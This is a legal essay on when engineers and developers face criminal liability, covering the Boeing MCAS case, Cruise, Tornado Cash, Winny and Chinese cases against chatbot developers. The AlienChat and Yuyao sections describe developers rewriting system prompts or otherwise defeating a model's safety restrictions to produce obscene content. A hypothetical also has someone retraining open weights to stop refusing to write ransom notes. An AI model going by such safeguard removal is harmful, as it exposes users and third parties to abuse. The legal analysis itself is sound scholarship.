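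A single faulty sensor could activate MCAS. According to the FAA (2020), the American aviation regulator, a pilot could counter the stabiliser's movement with a switch on the controls, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser a fixed amount from its current position, so after several commands the pilots could no longer hold the nose up by pulling back on the controls. The aircraft had two sensors, but the warning that they disagreed worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

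A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed, according to Fortune (2024). American prosecutors charged nobody with designing MCAS badly. They had no obvious homicide statute for deaths in Indonesia and Ethiopia, but American law clearly covered any lies to the FAA.

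Prosecutors charged Mark Forkner, the 737 MAX's chief technical pilot. Forkner checked that the simulators behaved like the aircraft and advised the FAA on what pilots needed to learn. He was neither a test pilot nor an engineer. Boeing had originally designed MCAS for high speeds and later extended it to low ones. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*, Forkner discovered an important change to MCAS in November 2016 and hid it from the FAA officials who decided on pilot training. Those officials deleted MCAS from their report, and it never appeared in U.S. airlines' manuals.

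Prosecutors could offer the jury a financial motive. The FAA accepted short computer-based training, while simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per plane, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. Prosecutors also had a message Forkner sent a colleague after a strange simulator session: "So I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)."

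The last word of that message was a problem for the prosecution. If Forkner had misled the FAA without knowing it, he had committed no fraud up to then, so the case depended on what he learned in November and whether he kept quiet afterwards. AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution* describes the evidence. David Loffing, a senior Boeing engineer, testified that Forkner telephoned him after the session and that he confirmed the extension to low speeds. The defence answered that no email, text or memo recorded such a call. Boeing's engineers had also kept sending Forkner's group a document that described the old version. A Boeing test pilot added that the simulator had malfunctioned, and that MCAS could not have activated in the conditions it was simulating.

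Forkner originally faced six charges, but only four counts of wire fraud went to the jury. In March 2022 the jurors acquitted him of all four in less than two hours. They only had to find the telephone call doubtful, which was reasonable without a written record, so their verdict does not mean that they believed him about it.

### The scapegoat complaint

Forkner's lawyers told the jury that Boeing and FAA officials were using him to avoid blame. Richard Reed, a former FAA engineer who had worked on the aircraft's certification, called him "a small tooth on a small cog" and thought he was not guilty, though not innocent. Boeing had blamed two low-level employees for misleading the FAA. The Volkov Law Group's *Boeing Technical Pilot Acquitted on Criminal Charges from 737 Max Safety Scandal* criticises prosecutors for pursuing a mid-level employee while senior officers and directors escaped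 prosecution.

The complaint is better as a criticism of the choice of charge than as a defence. If Forkner had lied, he would still have committed a crime, even if his superiors had done something worse. But a prosecutor who charges deceit will look first at whoever talks to the regulator, and at Boeing that person had not designed MCAS. The engineers who knew that MCAS had been extended to low speeds did not tell the FAA how important this was either, but it was not their job to brief the officials who set pilot training. When a company splits the work this way, some employees can know the truth while others make the false statements, and nobody is guilty of deceit. At Volkswagen, Liang knew enough of the truth and was involved enough in the false statements to be guilty.

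The case against Boeing ended without a trial. In 2021 the company agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement, including a fine of $243.6 million, to avoid prosecution for deceiving the FAA. Prosecutors later concluded that it had broken the agreement, and in 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. Under a new agreement in May 2025, Boeing would pay and invest more than $1.1 billion and the government would drop the charge, according to Fortune (2025). *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* (Wicho, 2025) reports that a judge granted the government's request to dismiss the case that November, although he disagreed with it.

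### Cruise's crash report

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car also hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the type of collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise's staff spoke by video the next morning to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, but did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but a poor connection spoiled it. Later that day the company filed a written report that also left out the dragging. More than 100 employees already knew about it, according to an investigation by Cruise's hired law firm, Quinn Emanuel.

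In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, improve its safety compliance and report to prosecutors every year. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Cruise kept to the agreement. Cruise had already agreed to pay the regulator a $1.5 million civil penalty.

Prosecutors charged no individual. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had resigned, and Cruise had dismissed nine other senior people. The statute allows up to 20 years in prison for falsifying a record to obstruct a federal investigation, but prosecutors must prove that the particular defendant intended to obstruct it. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and found that the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive regulators. An employee who drafted the report could say that he expected the video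 to show the dragging. A hundred people knew about the dragging and are possible witnesses, but their knowledge of it does not establish who decided to leave it out of the report.

The engineers who wrote the pull-over software faced no risk of prosecution for deceit because they did not file the report. A charge of causing injury by bad design would have met the same difficulties as one over the Tempe crash.

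### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it an offence for two kinds of company to give the authorities false or misleading information relevant to safety, or to withhold safety information they should provide. The first is the company that must take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives itself, and the second is a company licensed to operate vehicles with no responsible person on board. The maximum sentence for an individual is two years in prison.

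An aggravated offence applies when somebody dies or suffers serious injury, and carries up to 14 years in prison. The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland proposed it in 2022 for cases where the lie concerned an increased risk of the type of incident that then happened. That is a weaker link than ordinary causation, because a prosecutor would not have to prove that an honest answer would have kept the vehicle off the road.

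Senior managers can be criminally liable if they consented to the company's offence or connived at it, meaning that they knew about it and let it happen. So can the manager whom a company nominates to be responsible for the information it supplies. A nominated manager can be liable without having known that the information was false, but has a defence if he or she took reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to prevent the offence. In practice, that would mean checking how the engineers produced the test results and asking about anything that seemed to be missing.

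Suppose the delivery-van company applies for authorisation and leaves out the testers' report on heavy rain. A van then kills the man changing his tyre. If the braking engineer gave the report to the nominated director, and the director removed it from the application, the director faces up to 14 years in prison and the engineer has committed no offence under these provisions. If the engineer hid the report and the director had checked the records properly, the director has a defence. Because the engineer is neither a senior manager nor the nominated individual, a prosecutor would have to charge her as an accomplice or under the general law of fraud. If the company had also taken every proper precaution, it might have committed no offence to which she could be an accomplice.

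Parliament let ministers bring most of the Act into force in stages. In June 2025, ministers announced that permits for small commercial passenger services would start early, in spring 2026. They scheduled the full authorisation system for the second half of 2027. The information offences depend on that system, so British prosecutors cannot yet use them against the makers of authorised vehicles.

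### Frontier AI laws

California's legislature considered a similar form of personal liability for the developers of the most powerful AI models. Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, originally required a company's chief technology officer, or a more senior officer, to certify every year under penalty of perjury that the company was complying with the bill's safety rules. Perjury in California is punishable by up to four years in prison.

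Startup investors and founders complained that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how somebody would misuse their model. Wiener correctly answered that perjury requires a person to state something he knows to be false, so an honest mistake would not be a crime. The clause would have applied to an officer who certified tests that the company had never run, but not to one whose properly tested model later caused serious harm. Wiener still removed the clause in August 2024, along with the bill's other criminal penalties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the weakened bill the following month, mainly because it singled out large models regardless of how people used them.

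The frontier AI laws enacted since then rely on fines. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the largest fine such a company could face for a single false statement is less than 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations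 that include supplying incorrect or misleading information.

These penalties apply to the company that develops the model. None of the three laws imposes prison terms on engineers or officers for a false safety report, although Senate Bill 53 protects employees who report certain dangers.

Older criminal laws still apply, but they leave a gap. An engineer who knowingly lies to a federal agency about a model's test results can face up to five years in prison under the general false-statements statute. That statute does not normally apply if she tells the same lie only to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports under Senate Bill 53. A federal prosecutor might charge her with wire fraud, but would have to prove that she schemed to obtain someone's money or property, as Forkner's prosecutors tried to do with the airlines.

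## Tornado Cash and Winny: software that runs without its author

Programmers can face prison for what strangers do with their software, even if they never lie to a regulator. Alexey Pertsev, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov founded Tornado Cash, software that hides the source of cryptocurrency payments, and thieves used it to launder about $2 billion. The founders argued that its core ran by itself and that nobody, including them, could stop it. Courts in the Netherlands and the United States have so far given that defence little weight, but Japan's Supreme Court acquitted the author of Winny, a file-sharing program, in a case that raised much the same question.

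### What the founders could change

Tornado Cash runs on Ethereum, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. Ethereum's currency is called ether, and anyone can look up which address paid which. This leaves a trail when a thief steals ether, but also when a nurse is paid in it, and her landlord can follow her spending.

A smart contract is a program stored on the ledger. The network runs it whenever someone sends it the right instruction, and its author can change it later only if they built in a way to do so. According to the Court of East Brabant (2024), which tried Pertsev, Tornado Cash used such contracts as pools. Each pool took deposits of one fixed size (0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether), so that nobody could match a withdrawal to a deposit by its amount.

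To use the largest pool, a person sends it 100 ether and keeps a secret code called a note. Some days later, the person gives the pool a mathematical proof that they hold a valid note, without revealing which deposit it belongs to. The pool then pays 100 ether to a new address. If 500 people have one deposit each in the pool, an observer with no other information has a 1 in 500 chance of naming the right depositor. The new address is empty, so it can't pay the network fee for the withdrawal, and paying from another of the person's addresses could identify them. A relayer, a server run by someone else, pays the fee and deducts it from the withdrawal.

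| Part | What it did | Could the founders change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pools | Took deposits and paid withdrawals | Only until May 2020 |
| Verifier | Checked the proofs | Only until May 2020 |
| Website | Let people use the pools without technical skill | Yes, by publishing new versions |
| Relayer software | Let someone else pay the withdrawal fee | Yes, by publishing new versions |

In May 2020 the founders set the address that controlled the pools to zero, so that nobody could alter them. That December they let holders of a new token, TORN, decide on future changes, but the three founders and a few investors received 30 per cent of the tokens. The founders could no longer stop a thief who sent instructions straight to a pool. They could have blocked him from their own website, but he might then have used somebody else's copy.

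### Pertsev's conviction

Dutch police arrested Pertsev in August 2022. In May 2024 the court convicted him of habitually laundering ether worth about $1.2 billion from 36 thefts, and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. It also confiscated his Porsche and about €1.9 million in cryptocurrency, according to the court's summary, Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*.

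Pertsev had argued that the users did the laundering and that he had merely given them a tool. The judges found that the software itself had concealed the money's origin. Dutch law punishes concealment even by someone who never controls the property, so it was no defense that users kept control of their ether throughout. The court then attributed the software's actions to the three founders, who had designed, launched and run it. In the court's view, the contracts were unstoppable because the founders had chosen to make them so, and Pertsev should have built in a way to prevent abuse if he had wanted one.

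The court judged Pertsev's state of mind by the same low standard as in Van Anraat's case, and found that he had knowingly accepted a significant chance that the ether was stolen. International and Dutch agencies had warned for years that criminals used similar services. Pertsev took part in chats about thefts. Police and victims wrote to ask for help, and the founders drafted a standard reply saying they could do nothing. Almost 30 per cent of the ether deposited came from crime.

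The court was right that a developer who gives up his ability to stop a system cannot use that inability as an excuse. But a defendant must have the guilty state of mind when he acts, and Pertsev could no longer change the pools after May 2020. To show what he expected at that time, the court relied largely on the bad reputation of services like Tornado Cash. Its best evidence that he knew of a particular theft comes from 2022, when he could affect only the website and the relayers.

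In March of that year, hackers linked to North Korea stole about $625 million from the online game Axie Infinity. The founders discussed the theft in a chat. Between 5 April and 19 May, the thieves put almost $450 million through Tornado Cash, about a third of the ether covered by the charge. On 15 April the founders announced that their website would block addresses under sanctions. Pertsev admitted he had known beforehand that this would not stop hackers, who could avoid the block by first moving the ether to another address.

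A conviction limited to Pertsev's later work on the website and relayers would have been easier to defend. The case is stronger on the relayers, since Pertsev was their most active developer and the Axie thieves used them to withdraw money. The evidence about the website is thin. L33tz's *Pertsev Appeal* reports an attendee's account of a preliminary hearing, where Pertsev's new lawyers said the website evidence came from 123 records of a single relayer over one week. The lawyers also want to examine the commercial software that investigators used to trace the stolen ether.

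Pertsev left detention in early 2025 to prepare his appeal. *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026), a report by the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports the developers, says that the appeal court had not set a date and that the moderator of a panel on the case hoped for 2027.

### Storm's trial and the change of policy in Washington

American prosecutors charged Storm with conspiring to launder money, to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business and to violate sanctions. On 6 August 2025, after a four-week trial in New York, the jury convicted him of the unlicensed-business conspiracy and could not agree on the other two charges, according to Foley & Lardner's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers*. His lawyers had argued that it is not a crime to make something with both lawful and unlawful uses. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) reports that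 they also pointed to the developers' efforts to block users in some places.

Prosecutors used a subsection that covers businesses transmitting money the defendant knows is linked to crime, although the offence sounds like a failure to get a licence. The jurors gave no reasons, but they may have been sure that Storm knew whose money was moving and unsure that he had agreed to help hide it. That distinction would resemble the one between the knowledge and purpose standards for accomplices.

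Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him, arguing that the evidence was insufficient. At a hearing in April 2026, a prosecutor implied that anyone whose funds had mixed with criminal funds might be liable too, according to Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*. The prosecution wanted to retry Storm in October on the two undecided charges. In August the judge moved the retrial to 26 April 2027 while the motion for acquittal was still pending, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Storm faces up to five years in prison on the existing conviction.

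In April 2025 Todd Blanche, the Justice Department's second-highest official, told staff in a memo to stop regulating cryptocurrency through prosecutions. Johnson and Shaw (2025), in *Top DOJ Official Todd Blanche Shut Down Crypto Enforcement While Holding Crypto*, found that he still held more than $150,000 in crypto investments at the time. The memo did not help Storm because it expressly excluded the subsection at issue in his case, as The Rage, a news site about financial surveillance, pointed out.

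Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the department's criminal division, said that "merely writing code without ill intent is not a crime", according to The Block's *Writing code without ill intent is not a crime* (2025). The department would not approve new charges under that subsection if the software was "truly decentralized", did nothing but automate transactions between users, and gave no third party custody and control of their assets. In *Acting Assistant Attorney General Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks*, Galeotti added that other charges might be appropriate if there was criminal intent. In 2026 Blanche told a bitcoin conference that liability depends on conduct, knowledge and intent, according to Bitcoinist (2026).

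Under this policy, prosecutors might never have brought the one charge on which the jury convicted Storm, but they could still bring the two on which it could not agree. The policy is also only a promise about how prosecutors will behave. Judge Failla ruled in 2024 that the statute does not require control over the money, so a later administration could charge a developer like Storm without any change in the law. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* (2026) mentions a bipartisan bill from February 2026 that would protect developers by statute.

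A separate American ruling did depend on the founders' inability to change the smart contracts. The US Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that unchangeable smart contracts are not property that the Treasury can sanction, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions the following March. The court did not decide whether the developers were guilty of any crime.

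### Winny

Isamu Kaneko, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, released the first version of Winny for free on his website in 2002. Winny passed encrypted files between users' computers without a central server, which made it hard to tell who had first offered a file. In 2003, two men Kaneko did not know used it to share games and films without permission. Police arrested them that November, and in May 2004 arrested Kaneko for helping them.

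The Kyoto District Court convicted Isamu Kaneko, Winny's developer, in December 2006 and fined him 1.5 million yen, then about $13,000. It found that he knew people widely used Winny to infringe copyright and kept releasing new versions. The Osaka High Court acquitted him in 2009. It held that the author of a program like Winny is an accomplice only if he encourages people to use it solely or mainly for infringement.

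In December 2011 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by four votes to one but rejected the High Court's test as too narrow. Under its own test, a person who distributes a program with lawful and unlawful uses can be an accomplice if someone goes on to infringe with it and one of two conditions is met. Either the distributor knows of and accepts a specific infringement that somebody is about to commit with the program, or he knows and accepts that more than an exceptional few of the people who obtain it are highly likely to use it to infringe.

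About 40 per cent of the files on the network seemed to be copyrighted works shared without permission, so the majority accepted that widespread infringement was highly likely. But it was not convinced that Kaneko had realised this when he released the versions in question. He had told users not to exchange illegal files. The dissenting judge, Takehiko Otani, thought Kaneko had been sufficiently aware that widespread infringement was likely.

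The criminal share of Tornado Cash, almost 30 per cent, looks similar, but the Dutch court measured it in ether, while the Japanese test is based on the number of users. A few dozen hacking gangs can deposit a very large share of the money and still be a tiny share of the users. Pertsev might therefore have escaped liability under the second part of the Japanese test. The first part would be a greater risk to him, because he learned of the Axie theft before the thieves laundered the money. Prosecutors would still have to show that he expected those thieves to use Tornado Cash and that he then did something to help them.

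### The neutral-tool argument and its limits

Judith de Boer, Pertsev's appeal lawyer, points out that nobody storms a car maker's office when a robber uses its car to get away. The fuller argument is stronger: the author of a general-purpose program acts once, before any crime, does the same for everyone, and cannot tell a thief from a dissident. Bota Jardemalie, a human rights lawyer who received asylum after Kazakhstan pursued her, spoke on de Boer's panel about how much activists depend on privacy tools. If the author knows only that some users will be criminals, she knows no more than a locksmith does. Punishing her would not protect anyone either, because the program keeps running; people kept using Tornado Cash's contracts while Pertsev was in prison. Honest depositors also enlarge the crowd that thieves hide in, yet few people would call them accomplices.

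This is a good defence of writing and publishing a program. It is a much weaker defence of what the author does next. If she keeps running part of the system, she acts again each time, with whatever she has learned in between. Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, the founders of a bitcoin service called Samourai Wallet, ran the central server that arranged its users' anonymous transactions. They pleaded guilty in 2025 and received prison sentences of five and four years. According to prosecutors, Hill had recommended the service to someone on a criminal forum who wanted to clean "dirty" bitcoin. No one could describe that as doing the same for everyone. (Chinese courts have also rejected a defence of "technical neutrality", from the developers of a chatbot.)

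Profit matters less than prosecutors tend to suggest. Locksmiths also charge for their work, and Van Anraat would have been guilty even if he had given his chemical away. Profit is useful as evidence when income rises with criminal use, because the developer then has a reason not to stop it. The Dutch court made this point about TORN, which gave Pertsev a financial interest in other people's use of the software, an interest Kaneko did not have.

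De Boer also asks whether somebody should be liable forever for code that nobody can change. If Pertsev had stopped working on Tornado Cash for good in June 2020, the case against him would have rested on what he expected from the pools when he released them. A court should then consider how likely he thought criminal use was at that time and disregard what he learned years later.

### From author to accomplice

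These cases suggest that a developer moves closer to being an accomplice when:

- she knows of a particular crime or criminal, as the founders of Tornado Cash knew of the Axie theft and Kaneko did not know of the two men;
- she keeps running or improving the system after she finds out;
- she knows that a large share of its users are criminals;
- she can still shut criminals out at little cost and does not;
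- her safeguards are ones she knows to be useless;
- she recommends the system to criminals, or adds features that mainly they need;
- she earns more when they use it.

Knowledge is the only item on the list that a conviction always requires. The third and sixth items can make even the first release of the software a crime. The others matter mostly as evidence, or because they involve a new act that a prosecutor can charge.

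Suppose an engineer approves the release of the weights of an AI model that is good at programming. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers, retrain it and remove its safeguards. A year later, a gang uses the model to break into a hospital's network and demands a ransom. The engineer cannot recall the gang's copy, just as Pertsev could not close the pools, but she has no relayers to maintain and earns no fees.

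When she released the model, she surely knew that somebody would misuse it. If one download in 100,000 goes to a criminal and there are a million downloads, the chance that at least one criminal gets a copy is 99.995 per cent, by the same formula as for the drone fleet's mistaken attacks. A court that considered only that chance would convict almost anyone who publishes popular software. The Dutch judges considered what share of the ether was criminal, and the Japanese judges considered what share of the users were criminals. One in 100,000 is far too small a share to convict her on either approach. If her testers had found that the model could break into company networks unaided, that would show how much harm one criminal could do, but not that more than an exceptional few of its users were criminals.

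A Dutch prosecutor could still cite the court's remark that Pertsev should have built in a way to stop abuse. The engineer's company chose not to keep the model on its own servers, where it could have cut off a customer, so she cannot defend herself by saying that she is now unable to stop abuse. The prosecutor would still have to prove separately that she accepted a significant chance that any given user would commit a crime.

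If the gang's members write to the project's help forum, explain what they are doing and ask why the model refuses to draft the ransom note, and she sends them a fix, she is an accomplice in almost any country. If she only reads in a newspaper that a gang has used the model, and publishes a better version for everyone a month later, she has a good defence in Japan unless she knows that the gang is about to attack again with the new version. Dutch judges might count the new version against her, as they counted Pertsev's continued work against him.

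Removing the official download page would stop some new users, but nobody who already has a copy. American and English prosecutors would have to show that the developer had a legal duty to act before she could be punished for leaving the page up, and the page is probably of little use to a gang that can find the same file elsewhere. Prosecutors would have a much easier case against a stranger who downloads the weights, retrains the model to write ransom notes without refusing, and sells the result on a criminal forum, because he would know that most of his customers were criminals.

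## AlienChat: developers jailed for what their chatbot wrote

Developers in China have gone to prison for loosening an AI model's restrictions even though their customers committed no crime. On 3 December 2026, an appeal court in Shanghai upheld two people's prison sentences over AlienChat, a companion app whose users had sexual conversations with artificial characters. A language model, a program that composes text in answer to a user's messages, generated the characters' replies one at a time, and the courts had to decide whose work those replies were.

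### From the launch to the appeal ruling

The two defendants, whom some Chinese newspapers call by the pseudonyms Wang and Li, started work on AlienChat in May 2023 and launched it the next month. They marketed it to young people as a source of intimacy and emotional support. The app sent users' messages to a foreign language model, which the defendants had not built, along with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer writes and users normally do not see. According to 扬子晚报's *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026), the trial court found that the developers had rewritten the system prompt to overcome the model's moral restrictions. They had also promoted the app with a chart of popular characters and rewards for the characters' authors.

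Police arrested both developers in April 2024 after a user complained, and the service closed. By then the app had about 116,000 registered users, some 24,000 of whom had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000) in membership fees. Users had held more than four million chats, according to 网易's *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (2026). The police examined the chats of 150 randomly chosen paying users. They judged 3,618 of the 12,495 chats (29 per cent) obscene and found obscene chats for 141 of the 150 users. The sample is good evidence of how paying customers used AlienChat, but it excludes the roughly 92,000 users who never paid.

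In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court convicted the developers of producing obscene materials for profit. It sentenced Wang to four years in prison and Li to eighteen months. Both appealed, and the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the case on 14 January and 21 May 2026. In December it changed the offence to producing *and disseminating* obscene materials for profit but kept the sentences.

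### Producing or disseminating

The authorities had disagreed about the offence from the start. 刘 (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, traces how the case against Wang changed.

| Stage | Offence |
|---|---|
| Police detain Wang | Producing |
| Prosecutors approve the arrest | Producing and disseminating; illegal use of an information network |
| Police hand over the file | Producing; illegal use of an information network |
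| Prosecutors bring the case to court | Disseminating |
| District court convicts | Producing |
| Appeal court convicts | Producing and disseminating |

Article 363 of China's Criminal Law covers both acts and gives them the same range of penalties, so the new label did not require a longer sentence. Chinese courts also cannot increase a sentence when only the defendants have appealed.

The distinction between disseminating and producing matters because a person can disseminate a text that somebody else wrote, but a charge of producing depends on who produced it. Each AlienChat reply went only to the user who had prompted it, and the district court accepted that the chats lacked the character of dissemination, so it turned to producing. If the user is the producer, he has made a text for his own private use, which is not a crime in China, and the developers have not helped anyone commit one.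 If the developers are the producers, they are principals, and the users' innocence does not matter.

Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, takes the first view. According to the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*, he thinks the developers supplied a tool and at most helped users generate pornography. He questions punishing them for helping when nobody has charged the users.

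The district court relied partly on China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, issued in July 2023, which make a provider responsible as the producer of what its service generates. But a regulation can make a company answerable to the regulator for a chatbot's output without establishing that a particular engineer committed the act named in a criminal statute. The court argued more persuasively that the developers had played a decisive role in creating the content.

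News reports on the day of the appeal ruling did not include the judges' reasons for adding dissemination. The judges may have thought that a service that delivers obscene text to thousands of paying strangers is spreading it, even if each reply has only one reader. If so, they could have convicted the developers without deciding who wrote the replies. But they kept "producing" in the conviction, so they presumably regarded the developers as the producers too.

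### What made the model write obscene replies

Wang's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, said that his client had edited the system prompt to make the characters livelier and better at meeting users' emotional needs. He said that foreign models of that period were already prone to pornographic replies, and that users steered their private conversations toward pornography. He also pointed out that AlienChat predated the Interim Measures. It kept running for about nine months after they came out.

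*AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026) reports that the district court found the model would not have kept producing obscene content without the repeated changes to the prompt, and that these changes served to make sexual conversations smoother. The court did not believe that they were meant to improve the characters. It also treated the wording of the prompt as evidence of intent. According to *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026), the developers' review process covered the characters' background stories but not what the characters or users said.

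Zhou asked the appeal court to hear AI experts and to order experiments testing whether the same prompt would necessarily produce pornographic replies. In January the judges adjourned because the case depended on complex technical principles. They wanted to consider whether an authoritative expert should explain those principles, and to finish examining the evidence before the lawyers argued about it. An expert chosen by the court testified in May. Zhou said the testimony was mainly about technical matters, such as whether large models have obvious defects.

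"Necessarily" is too strict a test, since a prompt can be responsible for much pornography without producing it every time. A more useful experiment would compare the developers' prompt with a neutral one. Suppose a laboratory replayed the users' messages from 1,000 chats with each prompt, and 290 chats came out obscene with the developers' prompt. If 200 came out obscene with the neutral prompt, the developers' wording would account for about 31 per cent of the obscene chats ((290 − 200) ÷ 290), which would support Zhou. If only 10 did, the wording would account for about 97 per cent, which would support the district court.

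Such an experiment would be hard to do properly. A language model can answer the same message differently each time, so the laboratory would have to repeat each test many times. Users' later messages also depend on earlier replies, and the foreign supplier may have changed or withdrawn the 2023 model.

Even a perfect experiment would not settle who the author was, because a user who asks for a sexual scene and a developer who removes the obstacle to it can both be "but for" causes of the same paragraph. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) helps separate their contributions. It defines a model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as the model plus an interface and the configuration that connects them, so the system prompt is part of the system. By these definitions, a foreign company made the model and Wang and Li made the system, while the users made the requests.

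A criminal court has good reason to focus on the person who helped produce obscene text in order to sell it. That would also explain why a court in Hubei province treated a user as the producer when it sentenced him to ten months in prison for writing pornographic novels with AI tools and selling them. He intended to profit from obscene text, and as far as anyone knows, the developers of his tools did not.

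Courts may assign responsibility for a chatbot's output differently in civil cases. A Chinese civil court refused to hold a company to a promise of compensation that its chatbot had invented, according to Huxiu. Covington's *China GenAI Litigation Update* (2026) finds that some courts in copyright disputes have held providers liable for infringing output whether or not they could control it. None of these rulings binds later courts, because China has no system of binding precedent.

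### Substantial control in Yuyao

A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, explained its reasoning more fully when it jailed six people who had developed a similar service. 新浪财经's *篡改AI模型生成淫秽图片、色聊收费* (2026) reported the verdict in September 2026. The leader, Zheng, had been a core AI programmer at a large games company. According to 法治日报's *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), he found a foreign pornographic chatbot in July 2024 and decided to build a similar one. His group overcame a model's safety restrictions and launched the service on an overseas platform in January 2025. Customers chose a character, paid for sexual chats, and could spend credits on pictures. The police caught all six in September 2025.

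The service had taken in only $24,000, but it had generated more than 370,000 still pictures and 6,000 animated ones. Examiners checked a random sample of 12,500 stills and judged more than 9,000 obscene. They also checked every animated picture and judged more than 5,000 obscene.

The defendants argued that the users had picked the characters and typed the commands. The court answered that users acted only within a technical framework the defendants had built, so the defendants had substantial control over the output and their conduct was a direct cause of it. Zhu Zhanglin, the judge in charge of the case, said that producing obscene material used to mean writing or editing it by hand, and that the law has to adapt now that machines generate it. She also rejected the neutral-tool argument.

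The point about the framework is not enough on its own, because it would also imply that a word processor's programmers wrote its users' letters. An English court might also ask, as in the case of the heroin syringe, whether the customer's free decision to request a picture broke the chain of causation. The Yuyao ruling is convincing because Zheng had set out to copy a pornographic chatbot and had turned a general-purpose model into one, so his customers' requests were exactly what he had prepared it for. Wang's purpose was more open to dispute, which is why the AlienChat court needed the wording of the prompt.

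The six received sentences of three years and one month to three years and ten months, plus fines, and none appealed. These terms are short for the number of images. Under a 2004 judicial interpretation, 200 obscene images are enough for a conviction under article 363, and 5,000 are enough for the highest penalty range, ten years to life. The examiners' sample of stills alone contained nearly twice the higher number. If the sample was representative, the service had generated about 266,000 obscene stills. The court nevertheless found the circumstances only "serious", which carries the middle range, three to ten years.

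Judge Zhu's remarks explain this leniency. She said that courts should make a reasonable reduction when a machine's speed has inflated the count, and should consider how far the material spread and what harm it did. She would distinguish pictures generated in bulk from those made on request, and public distribution from closed exchanges. This approach is sensible because the old thresholds were based on the assumption that a person with 5,000 pictures had gone to some trouble to make or collect them, whereas a few hundred customers can now generate that many in an afternoon. Without such a reduction, a developer's sentence would depend mostly on how many pictures customers generated.

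### A developer who adds no safeguards

Suppose a developer builds an app for practising English on a freely available model with few restrictions. Her system prompt does not mention sex and she adds no filter, but some users steer their conversations towards sex. The Yuyao reasoning hardly applies to her, because she has not overcome anybody's safeguards and the model would write the same replies without her prompt. She has control in the sense that she could add a filter, but being able to prevent the replies is different from producing them.

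Part of the Shanghai district court's reasoning comes closer to her case. The court also faulted Wang and Li for not carrying out a safety assessment, registering the service with the authorities or checking what the chatbot wrote. Zhu Wei, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law whom Cao quotes, thinks providers who neglect their safety duties should face legal consequences. But if neglect alone amounted to producing obscene material, every careless provider would be guilty of that offence. In the AlienChat case, neglect supported a conviction that rested mainly on the rewritten prompt.

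Article 286-1 of China's Criminal Law fits her better. It punishes network service providers who neglect their security duties, but only if they refuse an official order to correct the problem and serious consequences follow. The maximum prison term is three years. She would therefore get a warning first, which is what Zhou thought a start-up like Wang's deserved. The duties have become more specific since AlienChat closed. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes rules in force since 15 July 2026 that place special limits on AI services offering continuing emotional interaction.

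She would be at greater legal risk if she checked a sample of chats, found that 29 per cent were obscene, noticed that these customers paid the most, and changed nothing. Chinese law can treat a person who knows that harm will result and lets it happen as acting intentionally, much as with dolus eventualis. The prosecutor would still need to prove an act. The appeal court's change of offence could matter here, because a developer can disseminate obscene text without having removed any safeguard. If a private chat with a paying customer counts as dissemination, running the service with that knowledge might be enough.

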